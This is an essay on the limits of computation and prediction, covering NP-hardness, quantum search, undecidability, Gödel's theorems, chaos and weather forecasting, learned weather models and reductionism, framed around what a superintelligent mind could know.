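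OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate, on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction "some alien craziness".

The Unique Games theorem limits how well a mind can do when it settles for a good answer instead of the best one. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Similar thresholds follow for a large family of problems. These thresholds only matter if P ≠ NP, because otherwise a fast method could find the best answer. VP ≠ VNP doesn't depend on any such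 assumption.

Neither theorem rules out doing much better in a particular case. If the class consists of two gangs whose members have rivals only in the other gang, the teacher can find a perfect division in minutes.

### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

All these results describe the worst case. Engineers who check the design of a computer chip routinely solve satisfiability puzzles with hundreds of thousands of switches or more, even though 400 would be too many for exhaustive search. Their programs guess the setting of one switch and work out what follows from it. When they reach a contradiction, they find which guesses caused it and add a new rule that forbids that combination. One rule can eliminate an enormous number of settings. This works because most parts of a chip interact with only a few others. Fortnow expects no version of the October algorithm will ever beat these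 programs.

The travelling salesman problem is similar. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points on a chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours has hundreds of thousands of digits, but their program discarded nearly all of them in large groups.

Mathematics may be the best example. Finding a proof of a given length is, in general, as hard as any problem in NP, and exhaustive search would never reach even a one-page proof. AI models have still found proofs of famous theorems. Apparently the theorems people care about, or at least the ones AI has proved, have proofs with enough structure to guide a search.

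Fortnow asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. He may be too optimistic about those other means, since a month later he still hoped that P = NP would help cure diseases. Codes are a special case because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in nearly every instance. Problems that arise in nature and industry usually aren't like this. So P ≠ NP could be true and still do little to stop a clever mind from achieving its goals.

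### What quantum computers add

A quantum computer can hold a combination of all $2^n$ answers, but measuring it gives only one of them, at random. If the machine did nothing else, its user would do no better than by guessing. Aaronson uses the subtitle of his blog to correct the common claim that a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

The advantage comes from numbers called amplitudes. Each possible answer has one, and its square gives the probability of seeing that answer. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. Suppose that one of four boxes contains a prize.

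1. Start with an amplitude of ½ for each box, so that each has a probability of ¼.
2. Check all four in combination, in a way that reverses the sign of the right box. The amplitudes are now −½ for the prize and ½ for the others, and their average is ¼.
3. Replace each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The wrong boxes get ½ − ½ = 0, and the right one gets ½ + ½ = 1.

One check finds the prize with certainty, whereas a person opening boxes might need three. With more boxes, each round increases the right box's amplitude only a little, and the number of rounds grows as the square root of the number of boxes. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do better if it can only check answers. A search through $2^n$ answers therefore takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, and $10^{120}$ steps would be enough to search about 800 yes-or-no unknowns instead of 400.

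Quantum computers offer a larger speedup when a problem has the right structure. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers is exponentially faster than the best published methods for ordinary computers, because it uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. Nobody has found such a pattern in 3-SAT or proved that none exists.

An OpenAI proof from October settles how large a quantum computer's advantage over an ordinary one can be for a broad class of problems, a question Aaronson had wondered about since 1998. The problems are yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible input, and the advantage is measured by how many times each computer has to read a piece of the input. An ordinary computer that can flip coins never needs more than about the fourth power of the quantum computer's number of reads, and for some questions it needs nearly that many. The saving can therefore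 be huge, but not exponential. Where a quantum computer needs 100 reads, an ordinary one might need almost 100 million.

### Programs that never stop

Mathematicians have proved that some problems need exponential time, whatever the answer to P versus NP. One is deciding who wins from a given position in a version of chess that allows boards of any size. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, because it has only a finite number of positions.

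Other problems have no general solution even with unlimited time. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it the Judge.
2. Write a second program, the Rebel, that takes the text of any program and asks the Judge whether that program would stop if given its own text.
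3. If the Judge answers "it stops", the Rebel runs forever. If the Judge answers "it runs forever", the Rebel stops.
4. Give the Rebel its own text. Whatever the Judge says about it will be wrong, so the Judge can't exist.

This limit applies to every mind that a computer could reproduce, however large or fast. The theorem rules out a single method that is always right about every program, but it allows one that is right about most programs and sometimes returns "unknown". It also doesn't make it permanently unknowable whether any particular program stops. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Before November 2026 nobody knew whether that program would stop, and now we know that it won't.

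People have settled whether each program below a certain size ever stops. In 2024 an online collaboration finished doing this for all of Turing's machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank strip. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. The question quickly becomes much harder for larger machines, and mathematicians have built one with fewer than a thousand states that runs forever only if the standard axioms of mathematics are free of contradiction.

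### What Gödel proved

That machine is an example of what Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. His first theorem applies to any system of axioms that is consistent, can express basic arithmetic, and has proofs a computer could check. Any such system can express a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Turing's result shows why, at least for systems that prove only true statements. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found the one for a given program. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So some programs must run forever although the system can't prove that they do.

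Gödel's theorem rules out a final list of axioms from which every truth of arithmetic follows. But it doesn't show that any truth is unprovable in every system, because any truth can be added as an axiom. For instance, Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of numbers always reach zero, although they may first grow enormous. It follows from the usual axioms of set theory, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it doesn't follow from those of arithmetic. It is hard to know which new axioms to trust. Gödel's second theorem implies that a mind reasoning from a fixed, consistent list of axioms for arithmetic can't use them to prove that they are consistent.

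Gödel's theorems don't give humans an advantage over machines, or machines an advantage over humans. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that they put people above machines, because a person who is given a machine's axioms can construct Gödel's statement and see that it is true, while the machine can't prove it. But the machine can prove that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent. To know that the statement is true, a person has to know that the axioms are consistent, and people have been wrong about consistency before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that there was a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic.

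### A physical property that no method can always determine

These limits also apply in physics. The spectral gap of a material is the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. A small enough disturbance can't excite a material with a gap, but even the smallest can excite one without, so the two kinds of material behave very differently at low temperatures. Physicists would like a general way to calculate whether a material has a gap from the forces between its particles.

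Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015) that no general method can determine whether a material has a spectral gap. They considered an endless flat grid of particles in which each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, and the interaction is the same everywhere. For any program, they showed how to design an interaction so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of the program running. If the program stops, the record adds energy, and they chose the amount so that the material has a gap exactly when the program stops. Anyone with a general method for finding gaps could therefore solve the halting problem.

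Here a mind could know the exact law that governs every particle and still have no reliable way to work out a basic property of the whole system. More intelligence wouldn't help, because every computable mind has the same limit.

The proof leaves many cases open. It uses a model whose particles have an enormous number of possible states, and no known material resembles that model. Physicists have proved that some simpler models have a gap and that others don't. Real materials are also finite, and a computer can in principle calculate the gap of any finite grid, although the time needed may grow exponentially with the grid's size.

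Physicists have difficulty extrapolating from small grids to large ones. In some of the models Cubitt and his colleagues constructed, every grid up to a certain size looks as if it will have no gap, but a gap suddenly appears in larger ones. No general method can calculate how large a grid must be before its behaviour reliably shows how larger grids will behave.

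## How far a mind can predict or simulate the world

Even when people know the relevant laws well enough, they often can't predict what will happen because they don't know the present exactly. Many systems are chaotic, meaning that a tiny error about the present soon grows into a large one. Undecidable problems rarely stop people from predicting things.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, illustrates chaos with a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction among three discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If two balls approach a disc side by side, a tiny distance apart, they hit its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so they drift apart on the way to the next disc. Given these dimensions, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

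Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays useful:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

where

- $T$ is the prediction horizon;
- $\delta_0$ is the error in the starting measurement;
- $\Delta$ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate;
- $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. An error doubles every $0.69/\lambda$ units of time.

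Better measurements extend predictions only a little, because the length of a prediction grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring a million times more precisely halves the starting error about 20 times, so the error must double about 20 more times before it becomes intolerable. If errors double every day, that adds about 20 days. In the pinball machine, someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error is as large as a disc's radius. Someone who knows it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, can predict fewer than 12.

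Quantum mechanics would let an intelligence predict about 22 bounces of such a heavy ball, not the maximum of 12 that Heninger concludes it allows. The uncertainty principle trades precision in position against precision in speed. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the best compromise leaves an uncertainty in position about ten million times smaller than an atom. The jittering atoms in the ball and the discs would probably ruin the forecast before the 22nd bounce. Heninger's main point still holds, because even this much extra precision adds only ten bounces.

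Laplace's imagined intelligence avoids the problem only because it knows the present perfectly. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) concludes from this that "determinism and predictability are not the same thing".

Averages are often easier to predict than particular events. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson (2023) warn in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that averages aren't always predictable either. Some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour, and in others the averages change unpredictably.

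### Lorenz's stronger claim about the weather

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a three-variable model of moving air, which the formula above describes well. In 1969 he proposed a stricter limit on predicting fluids that move on many scales at once. Within a fixed time, two almost identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two chosen at random, and that time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". People now call both ideas the butterfly effect.

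His stronger claim depends on small eddies changing faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. Suppose the largest eddies take a day, and an error needs about one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. If a forecaster's instruments improve to detect eddies half as wide, she can forecast 0.63 days further ahead. The next halving of the width adds 0.40 days, and the one after that adds 0.25. However many times she halves it, she can never forecast more than 2.7 days ahead. Under the simple formula, every halving of the error would add the same amount of time.

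Real air has a smallest size of eddy, because its stickiness smooths out anything smaller. Below that size the simple formula applies again, so in theory she could extend her horizon without limit by shrinking her starting error. But consider a 10-metre-a-second wind with eddies a kilometre across, which turn over in about 100 seconds. On Valadão and colleagues' figures, to forecast another 100 seconds ahead she would have to shrink the starting error by a factor of about $10^{13,700}$, which the random motion of molecules makes impossible.

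This argument makes a finite horizon plausible but doesn't determine its length for the whole atmosphere. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from an early computer model whose errors doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as he later acknowledged. In more recent simulations with nearly perfect starting data, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

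### Weather models that learn

For decades, forecasters have relied on simulations that compute the air's behaviour step by step from the laws of physics. Learned models are neural networks that developers fit to about 40 years of past weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models now beat the best physics simulations on many common measures. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that learned models have done so for forecasts of up to ten days and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

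This success also refuted an earlier estimate that forecasting from past records would need about $10^{30}$ years of data. The estimate assumed that forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today, but neural networks can generalise from days that are only partly similar.

However, small errors grow differently in learned models than in the atmosphere. Researchers test this by starting many forecasts from almost identical states and measuring how quickly they diverge. The tiniest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics simulations, but slowly and steadily in most learned models. Chen and colleagues found that four newer models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly, though they tested only one five-day period.

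Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on occasional snapshots of those variables. A network can apparently learn the average effect of small motions without reproducing the errors they cause.

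Their test on Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model, is less clear. The version that uses 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its own errors also have more chances to build up.

The team also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather. Yet one network was accurate to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. These networks evidently simulate a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so the slow growth of their errors doesn't show that real weather is predictable for longer.

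The strongest evidence for a longer horizon comes from Vonich and Hakim. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, to work backwards from the actual weather of 2020 and find the starting states that would have given the best forecasts. Across 732 starting times, these states cut the average ten-day error by 86 per cent, and in a smaller set of longer tests the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

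This method can't make real forecasts, because it uses the future weather to choose the starting state. The adjusted states may also describe the atmosphere less accurately than they seem to. When the researchers gave them to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

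On this evidence, learned models make somewhat more accurate forecasts within the old horizon, using much less computation, but they haven't extended the horizon. A real forecast that predicted day-to-day weather a month ahead would be the first good sign that they had.

### The cost of simulating quantum systems

Chaos can prevent accurate forecasts even when the calculations are easy, but in quantum mechanics the calculations themselves can be too large for any ordinary computer. A complete description of several two-state particles needs an amplitude for every combination of their states. Ten particles have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe can hold about $10^{90}$ bits, too few to store that many amplitudes.

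Physicists often don't need the whole list. If the 300 particles are independent, 600 numbers are enough, two for each particle. Entangled particles are harder because no one can fully describe them separately. In a chain where each particle is entangled mainly with those nearby, two small tables of numbers per particle can give an excellent approximation. With tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, the whole chain needs six million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. Mathematicians have proved that a compact description like this exists for the lowest-energy state of any chain with a spectral gap. For molecules, chemists use a different shortcut. They track how densely the electrons are spread through space instead of every combination of their positions.

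These shortcuts tend to fail when many particles become strongly entangled. A system that starts simple often becomes more entangled over time, and the tables may then have to grow exponentially with the length of the simulation.

A quantum computer could avoid the long list because its parts can be entangled too. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed the idea in 1981, and in 1996 Lloyd showed that such a machine could imitate any system whose particles interact only a few at a time. It would need roughly one quantum bit per two-state particle, and the number of steps would grow only moderately with the size of the system. Each run reveals only one combination, so estimating an average would take many runs.

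Even quantum computers probably can't find the lowest-energy state of every material quickly. But a material may not reach that state either. When liquid glass cools, for instance, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, although an orderly crystal would have less energy. Predicting how the glass behaves therefore doesn't require knowing its lowest-energy state.

### Computational irreducibility

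The physicist Stephen Wolfram believes that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that they have no shortcut and the only way to learn what happens after a million steps is to work through all of them. In *Philosophical implications*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, he concludes that scientists who knew all the basic laws would still face "an endless series of questions".

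Wolfram often uses rows of black and white cells as examples. In the pattern he calls Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was black, and white otherwise. Working step by step from one black cell to row 1,024 takes about a million cell updates, but algebra shows immediately that the row has just two black cells, 1,024 places to either side of the first. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated, but its pattern looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether there is a real shortcut for calculating its central column.

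Mathematicians have proved that some computations can't be shortened much. A theorem from 1965 implies that, for any reasonable time limit, some problems can be solved within that limit but not in far less time. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, is a conjecture. It follows from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the idea that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as a universal computer. Even if he is right, approximate shortcuts may exist. For example, Pangu-Weather forecasts the weather 24 hours ahead in one step, while a physics simulation needs many short steps to cover the same day. An exact answer might require all those steps, but chaos prevents an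 exact weather forecast anyway.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Suppose a computer has to print at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, and the printer is connected to the lamp so that printing "on" switches it off and printing "off" switches it on. The forecast will be wrong even if the computer knows the whole design, although nothing in the system is chaotic or hard to calculate. An observer who doesn't affect the lamp can read the printout and correctly predict whether the lamp will be on.

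The lamp uses the computer's answer to make that answer false, just as the Rebel program did with the answer from Turing's Judge. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world governed by Newton's laws, no machine could fully predict its own future. In 1995 the physicist Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the states of a system that includes the observer. To see why, suppose a world consists of 15 switches, 10 of which are the observer's memory. The world has 32,768 possible states but the memory has only 1,024, so many different worlds must leave the observer with the same memory.

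Wolpert proved related results in 2008 that hold whatever the laws of physics are. They imply that two predictors can't both be infallible about each other. If the first has to show the same digit as the second, and the second has to show a different digit from the first, at least one will fail.

This matters for elections and markets, but little for astronomy, since planets don't react to forecasts. Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions. Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, so that a published forecast of $p$ per cent produces an actual turnout of $80 - p/2$. A forecast of 53.3 per cent will then come true. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the published figure. The lamp has no such forecast because it jumps from one state to the other.

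### The falling apple and the pinball machine

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where people as gifted as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after six or seven weeks, or about four million bits, and starts again ten years later. Scientists work out that each batch of bits is a picture of a world with five spatial dimensions, and by the fifth batch they can predict what the next picture will look like.

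Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory. He accepts that even a perfect learner can expect each bit to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a video contains far more bits than that.

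The apple is a poor example, because the video contains almost no evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. By the third frame, a fifteenth of a second after the first, the apple has fallen about two centimetres. General relativity changes that distance by less than the width of an atom. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* adds that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, so a mind that prefers simple theories would prefer Newton's. A superintelligence might well list general relativity as a candidate, but it would need other observations, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, to choose it.

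Heninger and Johnson argue that chaotic systems are often so hard to forecast that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

Both intuitions can be right because they concern different kinds of information. Laws can be short, and a fast mind might infer them from very little data. Describing the exact state of the world takes far more information, and chaos makes any measurement of that state less useful for prediction as time passes. Each bounce in the pinball machine removes about 2.3 bits of knowledge about the ball's position. A mind that deduced the machine's rules from a single photograph would still lose track of the ball after a few bounces, because no amount of thought could recover decimal places that nobody had measured.

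### Steering and waiting

Heninger goes further and claims that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without prediction. His own description of professional pinball players counts against this. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the discs. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the best players can keep a ball in play for days.

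Steering can require much less information than prediction. Suppose a player could nudge the ball before every bounce and wanted to keep it within a millimetre of a planned path. Since errors grow about fivefold per bounce, she would have to correct its position to within a fifth of a millimetre each time. She could continue indefinitely without knowing where an undisturbed ball would be 12 bounces later. Engineers similarly control the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors with fast corrections instead of long forecasts.

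This works only if the controller can act quickly and strongly enough. If a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere could prevent one, as a commenter in the same discussion observes, but choosing the right flap a month ahead would take the forecast that chaos rules out. Another option is to avoid depending on the unpredictable part. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter expects a superintelligent adviser to propose plans that don't need impossible predictions. Someone who builds a sea wall, for example, doesn't have to know the date of the next storm. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that a machine could therefore outsmart people despite these limits, which seems right, since chaos limits its human opponents too.

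If nobody can predict a system or safely steer it without learning more, someone has to run an experiment in real time. Genewein and colleagues count this delay among the limits on superintelligence. Running many experiments at once saves time if researchers can plan them all in advance, but not if each depends on the result of the last. Ord applies the same reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If every generation takes at least a month to build and test, there can be at most 12 generations a year, however clever the designers become.

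Learned models can eliminate some of this waiting, but only after people have gathered the observations needed to train them. A learned weather model can produce a ten-day forecast almost at once because it was trained on four decades of records.

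## What would follow from a unified theory of physics

Weather forecasters already know the laws of moving air, so a final theory wouldn't help them forecast further ahead. To work out how it would help anyone else, we have to separate three questions that people often treat as one: whether the fundamental laws fix everything else about the world, whether someone could derive everything else from those laws, and whether the derivation would explain what was derived.

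The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how the answers can differ. The game takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Enthusiasts have built a starting pattern that sends out a stream of small moving shapes, with a shape for every prime number and a gap for every number that isn't prime.

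The rules and the starting pattern fix the gap at 91, and someone could derive it by applying the rules to every cell for thousands of steps. But she could do this correctly and still not know why the gap is there. The explanation is that 91 is 7 times 13, and the rules contain nothing about multiplication. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) notes that philosophers often use this game to illustrate laws about large patterns that follow from the basic rules only by "grotesquely long" derivations.

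The laws of physics determine less than the rules of Conway's Game of Life do, because even with a complete starting state, quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each possible measurement result. Someone can still believe both that physics determines everything that can be determined and that nobody will ever derive biology from it.

### What physicists already know

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists now had all the laws they needed for a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, says Dirac also included biology, and adds that we ought in principle to be able to predict human behaviour.

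Dirac's claim survived some large discoveries. Physicists found the neutron in 1932 and worked out in the 1960s that protons and neutrons consist of quarks. Chemists kept using the same equations because the electrons in an atom respond to almost nothing about the nucleus except its charge and mass.

Weinberg made the best-known case for reduction in his book *Dreams of a Final Theory*. He asks why a piece of chalk is white. The answer depends on which colours of light its molecules absorb, which depends on how their electrons behave, which depends on quantum mechanics and the Standard Model. Weinberg thought that all chains of "why" lead to the same few principles. He expected chemistry to continue after a final theory, which would end only "the ancient search for those principles that cannot be explained" by deeper ones (quoted in Kiefer, 2023, *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search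 for a theory of everything*).

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, goes further than Dirac and argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. He means the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. His argument depends on how much energy particles have when they interact.

| Process | Energy per particle, in electronvolts |
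|---|---|
| A proton travelling in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| A bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen | 18 million |
| Carroll's upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion |
| Collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly | 100 billion |
| The scale at which quantum gravity should become strong | 10<sup>28</sup> |

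Unknown physics at high energies would add extra terms to the equations for low energies, but these terms shrink as the gap between the two energies grows. New physics just above 100 billion electronvolts should change the equations for a carbon bond by no more than about one part in 30 billion. This estimate assumes the numbers multiplying the extra terms are neither huge nor tiny, as physicists find in theories where they can calculate them.

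An unknown particle might still matter if it were all around us. To affect a cell, it would have to push on the cell's electrons or nuclei, and quantum field theory implies that collisions between ordinary particles would then sometimes create it. Experimenters at CERN measured how many kinds of light, weakly interacting particle such collisions produce and got 2.984 ± 0.008. The three known neutrinos account for all of them. Neutrinos hardly affect us, since about 10<sup>21</sup> pass through a person in a lifetime and perhaps one hits anything. Colliders might have missed heavier particles, but if there were more than about three per litre, we would have detected their gravity.

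Carroll also considers unknown forces. Any new force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two people is too weak to notice. At a thousandth of a millimetre, experiments have not ruled out a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but electromagnetism would still be about 10<sup>27</sup> times stronger than that.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that leading thinkers in many periods would have claimed to understand the physics of everyday life, probably including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton. Carroll's paper answers this well. A quantum field theory comes with an estimate of the energies at which it should stop working, whereas nothing in Newton's law of gravity showed where it would fail. It might have failed for very strong gravity, very weak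 gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and physicists could find out only by experiment.

That estimate depends on the principles behind it, and Carroll lists ways they could fail. Particles might produce a force when arranged as a brain but not when arranged as a melon. Quantum events might only look random. Or the world might contain something that isn't physical. He sees no evidence for any of these, but his argument doesn't exclude them.

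If Carroll is right, a final theory would probably do little for biology, because it would change physics only at energies that cells never meet. Biologists have had the equations for the energies cells do meet since about the time of Dirac's remark, so what they still don't know isn't due to missing laws. A final theory might explain why the electron has the mass it does, but physicists have already measured that mass more precisely than any biologist needs. Edge's *A question no longer* makes the same point by distinguishing a theory of "everything", meaning the two dozen or so numbers in the Standard Model, from a theory of "every thing" that people encounter.

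Engineers are in a similar position. Carroll suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was the last new particle, force or fundamental law to be used in technology. All technology developed since then, including quantum computers, uses laws physicists already knew.

Carroll's claim is about what determines the everyday world. He says that understanding particles "doesn't help much with understanding psychology or economics", so people who point out that physics doesn't predict recessions aren't disagreeing with him.

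### Why Anderson said more is different

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the most famous attack on reductionism. Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, began by accepting the reductionist view that the same fundamental laws control everything, including our minds and bodies. But he denied the "constructionist" idea that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

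His simplest example is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws that govern the molecule don't favour one side of the base over the other, so a state that doesn't change over time must be an equal mixture of the pyramid and the same pyramid turned inside out. Ammonia follows this rule, with its nitrogen slipping through the base and back about 30 billion times a second.

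Larger molecules flip more slowly, if at all. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia and flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride flip. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms has a left-handed and a right-handed form, and at ordinary temperatures it never changes from one to the other. The sugar lacks the left-right symmetry of the laws that govern it. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and it also accounts for crystals, magnets and superconductors (materials that carry electric current without resistance).

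Broken symmetry makes derivation from the laws of physics hard because it becomes exact only in an infinitely large system. Anderson says that someone with the laws and a computer would have to do "two impossible things": solve a problem with infinitely many particles, then apply the answer to a finite number of them. Physicists avoid this by guessing the right shape first. For ammonia, they start with a pyramid, although no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape.

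His best evidence is the history of superconductivity. Experimenters discovered it in 1911, and by the late 1920s physicists had every law they needed to explain it. But explaining it took them another 30 years and a new idea, that electrons in a superconductor form pairs.

Physicists derived superconductivity late, after an experiment had shown them what to look for. Once they had the idea of electron pairs, they could connect it to the laws they already knew. The delay shows that derivation is hard for people, not that it is impossible, and a more capable mind might have thought of the pairs in an afternoon.

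In 2000, the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines made the bolder claim that some of the most exact regularities in nature would hold even if the fundamental laws were different. For instance, when electrons in a thin, very cold layer move through a strong magnetic field, the resistance across the layer can equal 25,812.8 ohms divided by a whole number. Experimenters get the same values to better than one part in a billion from different materials, including impure ones. Laughlin (2000), in *Mesoscopic Protection*, says that the large-scale organisation of matter "protects" such effects, which makes them "quite independent of microscopic details". He denies that they can be deduced from the microscopic laws.

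His last step goes too far. If many different sets of details lead to the same resistance, each of those sets still determines it. Physicists can also work out from quantum mechanics why the details don't matter, as Laughlin himself did for this effect in 1981 with an argument that covers a wide range of materials. He does show that a list of every impurity in the sample would be a bad explanation, because other impurities would have produced the same result.

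Laughlin attacks reduction and Carroll defends it, but both imply that a final theory would leave superconductors exactly as they are. Scientists can also use a higher-level law before anyone has derived it from a deeper one. *Emergence* (2025) points out that physicists can write down the equations for flowing liquids almost entirely from symmetry and conservation laws, and that astronomers use general relativity without knowing what lies beneath it. Such a theory still needs a few numbers, such as a liquid's viscosity. According to *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019), these can come from a deeper theory or from measurement, and the higher-level theory is equally valid either way.

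### Accidents that no law contains

Living things use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, although the laws of physics also permit the mirror images. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* treats this as an example of Anderson's view that obeying the laws is not the same as being determined by them.

Murray Gell-Mann, the physicist who proposed quarks, counted the handedness of life among the "frozen accidents", by which he meant chance events whose consequences last and spread. Crick had used the phrase for the genetic code. In *Simplicity and Complexity*, Gell-Mann (2001) reports that theorists had spent forty years trying to derive this handedness from the weak nuclear force, which treats left and right differently, and that none of their explanations had held up. He concluded that the first living things probably got their handedness by accident and passed it on.

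Human history has frozen accidents as well. Gell-Mann tells how the sharpshooter Annie Oakley, performing in Berlin in 1889, asked for a volunteer to let her shoot a cigar out of his mouth, and Kaiser Wilhelm II stepped forward. She had been drinking heavily the night before, but she hit the cigar. If she had missed by a few centimetres, the next thirty years of European history might have been very different. The outcome of that shot can't be derived from the laws of physics alone.

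Gell-Mann thinks the fundamental laws are simple and that most of the complexity around us comes from accidents like these. He contrasts this complexity with "logical depth", roughly the amount of computation needed to get from the laws to a result. When he was a student, the energy levels of atomic nuclei looked so messy that physicists expected the laws behind them to be complicated. The laws turned out to be simple, but the calculations were still too long for the computers of 2001.

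Greater intelligence helps much more with logical depth than with accidents. A mind with enough computing power could work out the energy levels of a nucleus without looking at one. If it knew enough about that evening, it could also work out the odds that Oakley would miss, but it could find out what happened only from evidence the event left behind. A cleverer mind would get more from the same evidence, but it couldn't recover an event that left no trace.

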